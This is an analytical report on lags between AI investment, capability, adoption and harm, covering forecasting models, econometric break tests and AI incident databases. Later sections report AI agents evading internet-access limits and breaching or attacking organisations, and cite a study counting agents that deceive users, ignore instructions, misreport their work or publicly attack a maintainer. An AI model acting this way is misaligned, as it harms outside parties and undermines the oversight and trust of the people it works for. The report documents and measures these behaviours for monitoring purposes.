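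*GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, covers the whole sequence from investment to economic output. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model assumes that a planner with accurate foresight chooses investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, so it accounts for spending ahead of capability, which would otherwise be a source of bias.

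The share of tasks that AI can do, $f$, depends on effective compute $C$ through

$$f=f_0+(1-f_0)\left(1-\frac{\log_{10}(R/C)}{\Delta}\right),$$

where $f_0$ is the share it can do at the start and $R$ the compute required for all tasks. The formula applies between the level where further automation begins and the level where it is complete. The distance between those levels, $\Delta$, is called the FLOP gap, measured in factors of ten. If the gap is four and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI goes from its starting share to every task in four years.

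The FLOP gap spreads automation over time, but it describes when AI becomes capable of each task. It is not a delay in using a capability that already exists. GATE's other source of delay is the cost of building quickly. For ordinary capital, the cost of adding $I$ to a stock of $K$ is

$$I+\frac{b\,I^2}{2K}.$$

With an invented value of two years for $b$, expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs 10% more than the price of the equipment, and expanding it by 50% costs 50% more. The cost of adding computing capacity rises even faster. The planner therefore spreads investment over several years, even though the model includes no delay for building factories.

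GATE can simulate workers moving to other tasks as soon as AI takes over theirs, or never moving, but not moving gradually. The difference between the two extremes is large because the remaining human tasks limit output. With GATE's default assumption about how easily one task can replace another, AI that could do half of all tasks in unlimited quantities would raise the economy's effective labour 2.9-fold if displaced workers stayed idle and 5.8-fold if they moved to the remaining tasks. Real workers would probably take years to move, so much of the gain would arrive late.

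In GATE's default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025) call this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They added options for slower labour movement, uncertain investors and developers who capture only part of the value of their research. With all three switched on, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. According to Cunningham, the model reaches full automation in 2034, when world output has grown tenfold.

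The missing delay may explain part of this. Critics told Potlogea and Ho that GATE doesn't model how technology spreads through the economy, which is the slowest step on the long-delay view. The omission could also help explain why GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, compared with the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate project. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting ten years for the returns cuts their present value by 61%. That wouldn't explain such a large gap on its own, and Potlogea and Ho also consider regulation and investors' doubts as possible explanations. They think the results are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but the results are at least as good a reason to doubt the model's timing.

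### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model only the link from compute to capability. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute. In their notation,

$$\text{growth of time horizon}=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\times\text{growth of compute}.$$

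Here $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute, and $\lambda/\beta$ measures how much algorithmic progress speeds up when experimental compute grows faster. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Adding human researchers to the model reduces this slowdown from 50% to about 45%.

They tested the relation within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained Llama models of every size on the same amount of text.

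OpenAI's own projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that basis, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. It is longer because more of the remaining progress takes place after compute growth has slowed.

These delays come from buying less compute. They are not transmission lags, because the model assumes that compute affects capability instantly. Whitfill and colleagues accept that training and releasing a model must take some time, but they can't estimate how much from their data because OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew at nearly constant rates from 2018 to 2025.

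Allowing for a lag between compute growth and model improvement would bring the forecast milestones forward. A six-month lag wouldn't change the fit to past data, but models would keep improving at the old rate for six months after compute growth slowed. If compute growth halved, every later milestone would arrive six months sooner than in the forecast without a lag.

| Step | GATE | Whitfill and colleagues |
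| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment to compute | Slower because rapid building costs more | Uses OpenAI's spending projections |
| Compute to capability | No delay | No delay |
| Capability to use at work | No delay once AI can do a task and has enough compute | Not included |
| Automation to output | Workers move at once or never | Not included |

A slowdown in compute growth would also be a second bend. If researchers recorded when compute growth slowed and when growth in the time horizon slowed after it, they could estimate the lag, provided METR could still measure the horizon by then.

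## Whether delays stay the same across periods

Anyone who forecasts with an estimated delay assumes that the next period will resemble the one the data came from. Monetary policy is the best place to check that assumption, because economists have studied its delays longer than almost any others.

### Monetary policy

In 1960 Milton Friedman argued that monetary policy acts with a long and variable lag. He and Anna Schwartz had compared the growth of the US money stock with 18 business cycles. On average, money growth peaked about 16 months before business activity peaked and bottomed out about 12 months before business activity did. In individual cycles, the lead ranged from 6 to 29 months at peaks and from 4 to 22 months at troughs. A central bank that tightened policy to restrain a boom might therefore deepen the next recession.

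Part of this lead comes from comparing a growth rate with a level. In a regular four-year cycle, a quantity that rises and falls smoothly grows fastest a year before it peaks. Money growth would then peak a year before business activity even if money and business activity rose and fell together.

A later paper, *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation*, uses British and US data from 1953 to 2001. It finds that monetary policy still took more than a year to have its peak effect on inflation, although both countries had changed their monetary arrangements many times. Faster information processing and more sophisticated financial markets hadn't shortened the lag much either. This is good evidence that a delay can outlast changes in policy and technology. However, it doesn't rule out large changes in the length of the delay, since 14 months and 30 months are both "more than a year".

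Estimates of the lag in monetary policy's effect on prices differ widely. Havránek and Rusnák (2012), in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, collected 198 estimates from 67 studies of 30 countries. They defined the lag as the time until prices fall furthest after an unexpected rise in interest rates. After correcting for weaknesses in the studies, they put the average at 29 months, with a standard deviation of 19 months.

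In about half of the estimates, prices are still falling when the researcher's graph ends, usually after five years. The last month on the graph then counts as the lag, so the length of the graph partly determines the result. The averages below, in months, show how large this effect is.

| Country | All estimates | Only those where prices stop falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 42 | 23 |
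| United Kingdom | 40 | 10 |
| France | 51 | 24 |
| Italy | 27 | 9 |
| Poland | 19 | 15 |
| Czech Republic | 15 | 15 |

Lags tend to be longer in countries with more developed financial systems, perhaps because banks there can protect themselves better against surprises. Studies that use monthly data report lags about four months shorter than those that use quarterly data. The period a study covers explains almost none of the variation in reported lags, but this is weak evidence that lags are stable over time, because many of the studies use overlapping data, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, and so offer few comparisons between separate periods.

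The delay also depends on the outcome measured. In *Short and Variable Lags*, Buda, Carvalho and colleagues found in daily data that consumption reacts to monetary policy within a week, recovers after a quarter and falls again after three quarters. Employment falls steadily for five quarters. One policy change can therefore have both a short lag and a long one. Similarly, AI progress can affect developers' revenue before it affects employment at their customers.

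### Acting before the change

Since 2009 the US Federal Reserve has relied more on telling investors what it is likely to do. Markets now often move before the Fed changes its interest rate, so a lag counted from the rate change looks shorter even if households and firms respond no faster. Dilts Stedman, Lusompa and An note in *Estimating the Effects of Monetary Policy* (2025) that the timing of this communication has changed so much that economists may need to adjust the period over which they measure a policy surprise.

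The economist Robert Lucas turned this kind of problem into a general criticism of forecasting models in 1976. A regression describes how people behaved under the policies they expected at the time. If policy changes, their expectations and behavior will change too, and the old coefficients will no longer apply. According to *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), Lucas gave three examples: consumer spending, tax credits for investment, and the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment.

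Suppose a government announces in July that firms that buy machines in January or later can deduct 10% of the price from their tax bills. A firm that planned to buy a $1 million machine in the autumn saves $100,000 by waiting. Orders fall before the policy starts and jump afterwards. A model based on years when machine prices changed without warning would predict neither change. If governments introduce such tax credits in every recession, firms will start postponing orders as soon as a recession looks likely, before any announcement.

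Dufour, in *Investment, Taxation, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, looked for this problem in US data from 1956 to 1972. He found a break in 1964–66, after which a standard investment model predicted too little investment, and he associates the break with the first tax credit. This supports Lucas, though a single break could have other causes.

Firms may delay adopting AI if they expect the cost of adoption to fall quickly. Suppose connecting a model to a firm's records costs $500,000 today, and the finished system would save $30,000 a month. If managers expect better coding models to reduce the cost to $400,000 in six months, waiting would cut the cost by $100,000 but forgo $180,000 in savings, so they start now. If they expect the cost to fall to $200,000, the $300,000 reduction exceeds the forgone savings, so they wait. Faster expected progress can therefore lengthen the delay, in which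 case a lag estimated when progress was slower would be too short. It could also shorten the delay if firms start reorganising before the models they need exist.

### Testing for a change

In a 2026 report for the think tank RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues recommend bringing econometricians into AI forecasting and building monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities. Econometricians have several tests for a structural break, a date at which the relation between two series changes, but all of them work poorly on short series.

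The simplest is the Chow test, which Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. It compares one model for the whole period with separate models for the periods before and after a suspected break. With $n$ observations and $k$ coefficients, the test statistic is

$$F=\frac{(S-S_1-S_2)/k}{(S_1+S_2)/(n-2k)},$$

where $S$ is the sum of squared errors from the single model, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums from the separate ones. A large value means that splitting the data improves the fit by more than chance would normally explain.

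With 200 quarters and four coefficients, $F$ has to exceed about 2.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level, which happens if the split reduces the squared errors by about 5%. With the 15 quarters of index data since 2023, $F$ has to exceed 4.1, so the split would have to reduce the squared errors by about 70%, and the test would detect only a very large change.

The Chow test also assumes that the researcher chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who picks the sharpest bend on a graph and then tests that date will too often find a break that isn't there. Donald Andrews's 1993 test calculates the statistic for every date in the middle part of the sample and compares the largest value with a stricter threshold. Even in a long series, the threshold for four coefficients rises from about 2.4 to 4.1. In a series of 15 quarters, only six dates leave more than four observations on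 each side, and thresholds derived for long series are unreliable for one this short.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. Their procedure finds the break dates that minimize the squared errors, then tests whether one more break would improve the fit enough to include it. If reasoning models changed the relation in late 2024 and agents changed it again in 2025, at least one of the periods would be too short to estimate a four-coefficient model with any confidence.

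Some changes are gradual. Epoch AI's framework for detecting accelerations, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looks for a single break, and Epoch AI accepts that real accelerations may be more continuous. Models with time-varying coefficients allow for this. They let each coefficient drift a little every quarter:

$$b_t=b_{t-1}+\eta_t.$$

The model then splits each surprise in the outcome between a change in the coefficient $b$ and noise. In a short series, the split depends mostly on how much drift the researcher assumed at the start. If the researcher instead estimates the amount of drift from the data, the estimate is often zero even when $b$ is changing.

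A change in the delay is even harder to detect than a change in the total effect. If persistence in a Koyck model fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the mean lag would fall from nine quarters to four. When the cause explains little of the outcome, the difference between the two persistence estimates reaches twice its standard error only with about 220 quarters of data from each period, or 110 years in all. Even then, the test would miss the change about half the time. Finding no break in 15 quarters of AI data is therefore almost no evidence that the delay has stayed the same.

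### Whether later inventions spread faster

Data on many inventions can show changes in adoption delays that aren't visible in one short series. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely between countries and technologies, and was shorter for newer technologies.

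This supports the short-delay view, but only for the first part of the process. Comin and Hobijn used the shape of a technology's growth in each country to estimate when it had arrived there. Their lag is therefore weak evidence of how long firms took to reorganise, which caused most of the delay with electrification. The average over 166 countries also includes many far from where the technology was invented, whereas AI's leading developers and many of its users are in the United States.

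Data on how long countries take to adopt inventions can exaggerate how much delays have shortened, because they leave out adoptions that happen after the data end. If the data end in 2003, they include a country that took 40 years to adopt an invention of 1850, but not one that takes 40 years to adopt an invention of 1980. The newer invention then seems to have spread faster partly because its slowest adopters are missing.

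Comin and Martí Mestieri later measured separately when a technology arrives and how widely people eventually use it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but falling further behind in how much they use them. Something similar may be happening among American workers, many of whom use AI for only a few of their tasks. Most of a technology's benefit may therefore not come sooner just because people start using it sooner.

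### How faster growth hides more of the effect

A delay can look longer, even if it hasn't changed, because the technology is improving faster. When a technology improves rapidly, most of the improvement is recent and has had little time to affect anything.

Suppose the cause grows as $x_t=x_0e^{gt}$, where $g$ is the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor. For growth of 25% a year, $g$ is 0.22, and for fivefold growth it is 1.61. If the lag weights decline exponentially with a mean lag of $m$ years, the effect so far is

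$$y_t=B\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{m}e^{-s/m}\,x_{t-s}\,ds=\frac{Bx_t}{1+gm}.$$

Today's level of the cause would eventually produce an effect of $Bx_t$, so the share of that effect already visible is $1/(1+gm)$. The second and third rows of the table use Epoch AI's growth rates for total computing capacity and for the capacity to run agents.

| Yearly growth of the cause | Visible share, mean lag of one year | Visible share, mean lag of three years | Years by which the outcome trails, mean lag of three years |
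| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 82% | 60% | 2.3 |
| 2.6-fold | 51% | 26% | 1.4 |
| 4.6-fold | 40% | 18% | 1.1 |
| Fivefold | 38% | 17% | 1.1 |

The last column gives the same gap in years, as the time since the cause was at the level that would eventually produce today's outcome. That was 2.3 years ago with growth of 25% a year and 1.1 years ago with fivefold growth. Although the mean lag is three years in both cases, an economist could conclude from the falling share that the delay had lengthened, or from the dates that it had shortened.

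The formula applies only if the eventual effect is proportional to the cause. That might be roughly true of the number of tasks AI agents complete, but it describes productivity poorly. In the *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* experiment, even a tenfold increase in training compute saved workers little time. If productivity depends instead on index points, which accumulate at a steady rate, the outcome falls behind by a fixed amount and the visible share of the effect keeps rising. With a mean lag of three years, the visible share would be 37% three years after the index began to rise and 71% after ten. Fivefold growth in compute therefore doesn't mean that 83% of AI's effect on productivity is still to come.

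### Possible breaks since 2024

A faster rise in AI capability doesn't by itself change how long customers take to respond to it. Several events since 2024 could have changed the pace of capability growth, customers' response time, or both.

| Event | What changed | Possible effect on a measured delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning models, from September 2024 | Capability rose faster | Less of the effect is visible, even if the delay is the same |
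| Agents, widely used from 2025 | Firms could hand over longer tasks | Shorter if firms need less reorganisation, longer if they have to solve problems of access and liability |
| Restricted releases, 2026 | Some customers got access later than others | Longer when counted from the model's completion, unchanged from its release |
| Training pauses, 2026 | Some development stopped | Outcomes keep rising while capability slows |

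Non-reasoning models did not start improving faster when reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model of February 2025, scored 137.6, five points less than the reasoning model o1 had scored two months earlier. So the acceleration in 2024 came from reasoning models, which improved faster. If firms also took more or less time to put them to use, the delay changed too, but capability data can't show whether that happened.

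The events of 2026 began with developers' safety decisions. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In early September, it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, and later that month it announced a wider pause after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra still came out in November, so releases did not stop for long.

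At 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point on the capability index. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 was more than six points wide, so nobody could detect a pause that short from the scores. A long pause would be much more informative. If the cause had been growing fivefold a year with a mean lag of three years and then stopped growing, the outcome would still more than double over the next year. A researcher who compared cause and outcome only within the same year might conclude that AI had suddenly become more useful.

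### Changes in the measures

A change in how adoption or capability is measured can look like a sudden change in adoption or capability itself. In late 2025 the Census Bureau widened its survey question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function. The reported share of firms using AI rose from roughly 10% to more than 17%, mostly because the question had changed. There are no answers to the new question from before the change, so a model that covers both periods needs a separate adjustment for the jump. It is safer to compare growth rates measured within each version of the question.

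METR can recalculate its old results, which changes the whole trend. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure included a mistaken penalty that made the curve of success against task length too shallow. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizon of weak models and raise that of strong ones, so progress looked too fast. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut equals about 1.3 months of progress. Someone comparing an uncorrected score from February with a corrected one from March could have mistaken the revision for a slowdown.

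Changing the tasks had a larger effect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that new tasks and testing software shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Although the models had not changed, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

Individual results also depend heavily on a few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out publicly available tasks. When METR changed the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the estimate also fell, to 9 hours, because the fitted curve became steeper. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The training pauses came after this warning, when the horizon could no longer reliably show whether the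 best models were improving faster or more slowly.

Epoch AI replaced the statistical method behind its index on 4 November 2026. The new method estimates a range of plausible values for each model's capability and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. According to Epoch AI, it keeps the fixed scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. These scores are 20 points apart, and the models came out less than 14 months apart, so any revision that keeps these scores also keeps the average rise between them at about 18 points a year. A revision can still change the slope before or after that period, or in parts of it.

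The scoring method could affect how sharp the April 2024 bend looks. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in the September data, which implies growth of 3 points a year between its release and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a new method gave GPT-4 a score of 124 (an invented figure), that growth would be 4.7 points a year, and the later acceleration would look milder. Researchers can check for this by fitting the old and new methods to the same benchmark results. If the bend appears with only one of them, it is probably a product of the method.

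## Recorded incidents as a late measure of harm

Harm is even harder to track than capability or adoption, because no agency surveys AI's harms the way the Census Bureau surveys its use. Most published figures are counts from two databases that rely mainly on news reports, so an event is usually counted only after someone notices it, a journalist writes about it and the story reaches the database.

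### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project that began in November 2020. Members of the public submit news reports, and editors combine reports of the same event into one entry. Its definition of an incident covers alleged harms and near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that uses articles from the news service Event Registry. The monitor also counts hazards, meaning potential dangers, which is one reason its totals are much larger.

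The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Past totals change as editors add older cases (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025). The newest year is usually the least complete, so early figures tend to understate growth.

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* puts the OECD's monthly incident count at 435 at the start of 2026, compared with a recent average above 300. The OECD's running total of incidents and hazards rose from about 17,629 in mid-September 2026 to about 18,935 around 10 November, or roughly 700 a month. Some of the additions may be hazards or older events, so the faster rise doesn't show that harm accelerated. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of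 all AI news.

### What else a count measures

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three influences on any incident count:

$$\text{recorded incidents}=\text{uses of AI}\times\text{harms per use}\times\text{share of harms recorded}.$$

Suppose that in one year the use of AI doubles, harms per use fall by 25%, and the share of harms recorded in the database rises from 10% to 15%. The number of recorded incidents then grows by a factor of $2\times0.75\times1.5$, or 2.25, while actual harm grows by only 50%.

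Press attention affects what share of incidents is recorded. In Booth (2026), *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, attributes part of the rise in recorded incidents to greater media scrutiny. He adds that journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of that coverage to the database. The trend also differs by type of harm. Reports of malicious use, such as scams, have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

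The number of recorded incidents also depends on how editors count them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that official definitions leave many practical decisions open. For example, if a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to a thousand people, an editor could record one incident or a thousand.

This choice can greatly change a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 entries for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the 2025 cases must come from three entries that each summarise many cases, one of which draws on an OpenAI statement about its users. The number of entries grew sixfold and the estimated number of cases grew more than 5,000-fold, but part of the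 increase in cases came from OpenAI releasing a figure.

### A method from public health

Epidemiologists face similar problems when they track a disease that many people never report. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues proposed adapting epidemiologists' methods to AI. They first estimate how many recent incidents have yet to appear in the database, then divide the incident count by exposure, a measure of how much people use the technology, and adjust for media attention. The result helps to place each type of incident in one of six phases, including "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion".

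Self-driving cars are a good test because California requires companies that test them to report the miles they drive. From December 2020 to November 2024, the cars drove 23.4 million miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile fell, although the fall could be due to chance. The figure of 1.67 overstates California's rate because some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

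Few other uses of AI have such a good measure of exposure. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people, Abraham and colleagues measured the popularity of eight software projects by their GitHub stars, halving each star's weight every two years. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they date the rise in deepfake incidents to March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. This date depends on GitHub stars being a reasonable stand-in for how many people make deepfakes.

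California requires self-driving car companies to report every collision within ten days, so these reports can be used to check the news-based incident database. The correlation between monthly collisions and incidents in the database was only 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it to 0.20, which could still be chance, so late reporting explains little of the mismatch. When one of these companies, Cruise, suspended operations in October 2023, news coverage increased while its collisions fell almost to zero.

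Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the statistics instead of using a model to assign the phases automatically. They show that someone who knows the industry can use incident reports to identify Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its exit in 2023. But they already knew this history, so the example is a weak test of whether experts could recognise such changes as they happen.

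### Correcting for late reports

Estimating the present from incomplete data is called nowcasting. If $n$ cases from a given month are in the record $d$ days later, and a share $F(d)$ of cases normally appears within that time, the estimated eventual total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n}{F(d)}.$$

For example, suppose 60% of cases enter the record within three months. If 40 cases from a given month have been recorded three months later, about $40/0.6$, or 67, will eventually appear. Even if the 60% is exactly right, this estimate has a margin of error of about 13 cases from chance alone. If the true share is 50%, the best estimate is 80, and if it is 70%, 57.

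Abraham and colleagues estimate the shares from past delays between incidents and reports. They assume that the logarithm of the delay follows a normal distribution, so that

$$F(d)=\Phi\left(\frac{\ln d-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. This allows for many short delays and a few very long ones. Their values for self-driving cars, 2.84 and 2.59, imply that half of the cases appear within about 17 days and 82% within six months. The average delay in the data is much longer, at 170 days, because some cases appear years late. The researchers correct only the latest six months, so by their own fitted curve nearly a fifth of the cases in the newest uncorrected months could still be missing.

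For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay is one day, possibly because news about deepfakes spreads quickly. But when nobody knows the date of a fraud, an editor may have to use the date of the article, which would make the delay look shorter than it was.

The correction can estimate only cases that will eventually be recorded. If only one harm in five is ever recorded, the 67 cases in the example represent about 333 harms, even if the delay estimate is accurate.

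The correction also fails when reporting speeds up or slows down. If journalists begin to cover AI more closely, 80% of cases might appear within three months instead of 60%. The 40 recorded cases would then imply a total of 50, but the old correction would still give 67 and falsely show a rise in harm. Abraham and colleagues leave changing delays to future work. They also assume that severe and minor incidents take equally long to appear. If deaths make the news at once and data leaks take a year, the method will overestimate recent deaths and underestimate recent leaks.

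Reporting of new kinds of incident also looks faster than it is, because the incidents that take longest to be reported aren't in the data yet. Recent inventions seem to spread faster for the same reason. When no incidents have been recorded, dividing the count by the share reported so far still gives zero, whatever that share is. Self-driving cars had no recorded incident in 57% of months.

### How quickly companies disclosed the 2026 incidents

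Several incidents in 2026 are dated precisely enough to measure the delay directly. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes breaches that began in April. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers the September incident that led to OpenAI's wider training pause.

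| Incident | Occurred | Developer discovered its models' role | First public disclosure | Delay from occurrence to disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agent bypasses internet limits | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days |

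The victim disclosed the attack in July, before OpenAI had established that its own agents were probably responsible. Anyone counting incidents by developer could not have classified it correctly for at least another four days. OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

Three incidents are too few to estimate a typical delay, and a single breach from April 2026 that came to light only in 2027 would raise the average sharply. The developers were also running tests or training in these cases, so they probably had better records than a company would have when a customer notices something odd while using an agent.

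New laws set deadlines for reporting some incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But these reports go to the authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the laws don't require anyone to publish them. Regulators may therefore learn of harm sooner without the public counts improving.

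### Whether more capable AI does more harm

For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 incidents and found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability. If harm rose reliably with capability, the capability index could warn of harm before the databases show it. Many policies assume a similar link when they use the computing power behind a model as a proxy for its risk.

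Many of her examples involve simple systems with one purpose. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that matched staffing to expected customers but left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes. In 2016, Chicago's police introduced a system that uses microphones to detect gunshots. It sent officers out about 70 times a day, and an evaluation eight years later found that they had become slower to respond to emergency calls. A news-based database could easily miss harm like this, because no single late response shows the pattern.

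Hoffmann's cases are good evidence that a system doesn't have to be advanced to cause harm. They are weaker evidence about how risk changes with capability, because they don't show how often people used each kind of system. Suppose a simple system harms someone once in 10,000 uses and a powerful agent once in 1,000. If people use the simple system a million times and the agent 10,000 times, the simple system causes 100 incidents and the agent causes ten, even though the agent is ten times as dangerous per use.

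Her review also appeared in October 2025, when widely used agents were new and most recorded incidents involved older systems. Deepfakes show how a particular capability can affect the number of incidents. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those from self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Booth links the increase in deepfake incidents to better and more accessible tools. Accessibility may have mattered as much as quality, since convincing fakes are unlikely to cause much fraud if only film studios can make them.

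Capability determines which harms are possible, but how many occur also depends on who uses the system, for what and with what safeguards. A general capability score therefore probably predicts total incidents poorly, even if it gives useful warning of new kinds of harm. Tests of specific abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, should be more informative.

### Why some countries record fewer failures

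In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) examined whether governments with better digital services have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. He argues that an efficient administration may deal with failures internally, so they never become public controversies. He used data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024 and compared each country with itself over time, while allowing for a common trend.

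The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database contained any incident for a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable was a United Nations index of online government services for the year before. Niu used the previous year's index to reduce the risk that incidents were affecting government services instead of the reverse.

A rise of 0.1 in the index, which runs from zero to one, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database contained any incident the following year. The standard error was about 5 points and the data covered only ten countries, so the true effect could plausibly be zero. A second model gave a statistically significant result, but it used only six countries because the other four had incidents in every year or in none. Better online services made no clear difference to the number of incidents per person.

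This is weak evidence that efficient governments hide failures. Countries with better services might have had fewer failures. Many recorded incidents also involve private companies or anonymous fraudsters, and a government website can't hide their mistakes. The study also doesn't show how long any effect takes, because Niu chose the one-year lag instead of estimating it. The United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so the data could hardly distinguish a one-year lag from a two-year lag.

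The study raises a serious problem for international comparisons. A country with few recorded incidents may have safe AI, little AI or few journalists who report on it. Comparing one country's incident counts across years doesn't remove the problem if its reporting habits change over time.

### Counting deceptive behaviour from public posts

Waiting for journalists to report incidents is a particular problem when an AI system misleads its user without causing obvious damage. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for such cases in posts on the social network X. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what users or developers want, but their count also includes related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

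The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or surprise, and contained an image or a link to a chat. One language model removed obviously irrelevant posts. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. The researchers kept posts that scored 5 or more and merged those about the same event.

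| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion on X can't easily explain the whole increase in incidents.

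Greater use of agents might explain the rise in incidents. The researchers had no figures for how many tasks people gave to AI systems, and developers released several new agents during those months. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, or about 1.6-fold between the middle of the first month and the middle of the last. If use by people who post about AI on X grew at that rate, incidents per use would have roughly tripled. But these people often adopt new tools early, so their use could have grown much faster.

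The scores are another source of uncertainty. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter threshold would have left only 182. On a test set of 52 posts, Claude's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the two human reviewers. But the researchers used the same posts to choose Claude from nine models, so its agreement would probably be a little lower on new posts.

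Some screenshots may be fake, and a mistake can look like deception. When an agent says it has saved a file but hasn't, the user may not be able to tell whether it misreported its work or misunderstood the task. In the highest-scoring case (an 8), an agent proposed a change to a widely used software library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. The maintainer documented the episode himself, and the owner later released the agent's instructions, which had not called for such behaviour.

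The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of these cases. Public posts can therefore reveal some behaviour long before it reaches a news-based record, if it ever does. They still miss cases where the user isn't on X, doesn't notice the behaviour or can't share their employer's data. Developers could find some of these missing cases by checking a random sample of their agents' tasks each month and publishing the share in which an agent deceived its user or ignored an instruction.

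## From test results to real-world events

Tests of dangerous capabilities could provide warning of harm long before any database records it. How much warning depends on which test is compared with which event. For hacking, at least one serious event came before the test result that drew the most attention.

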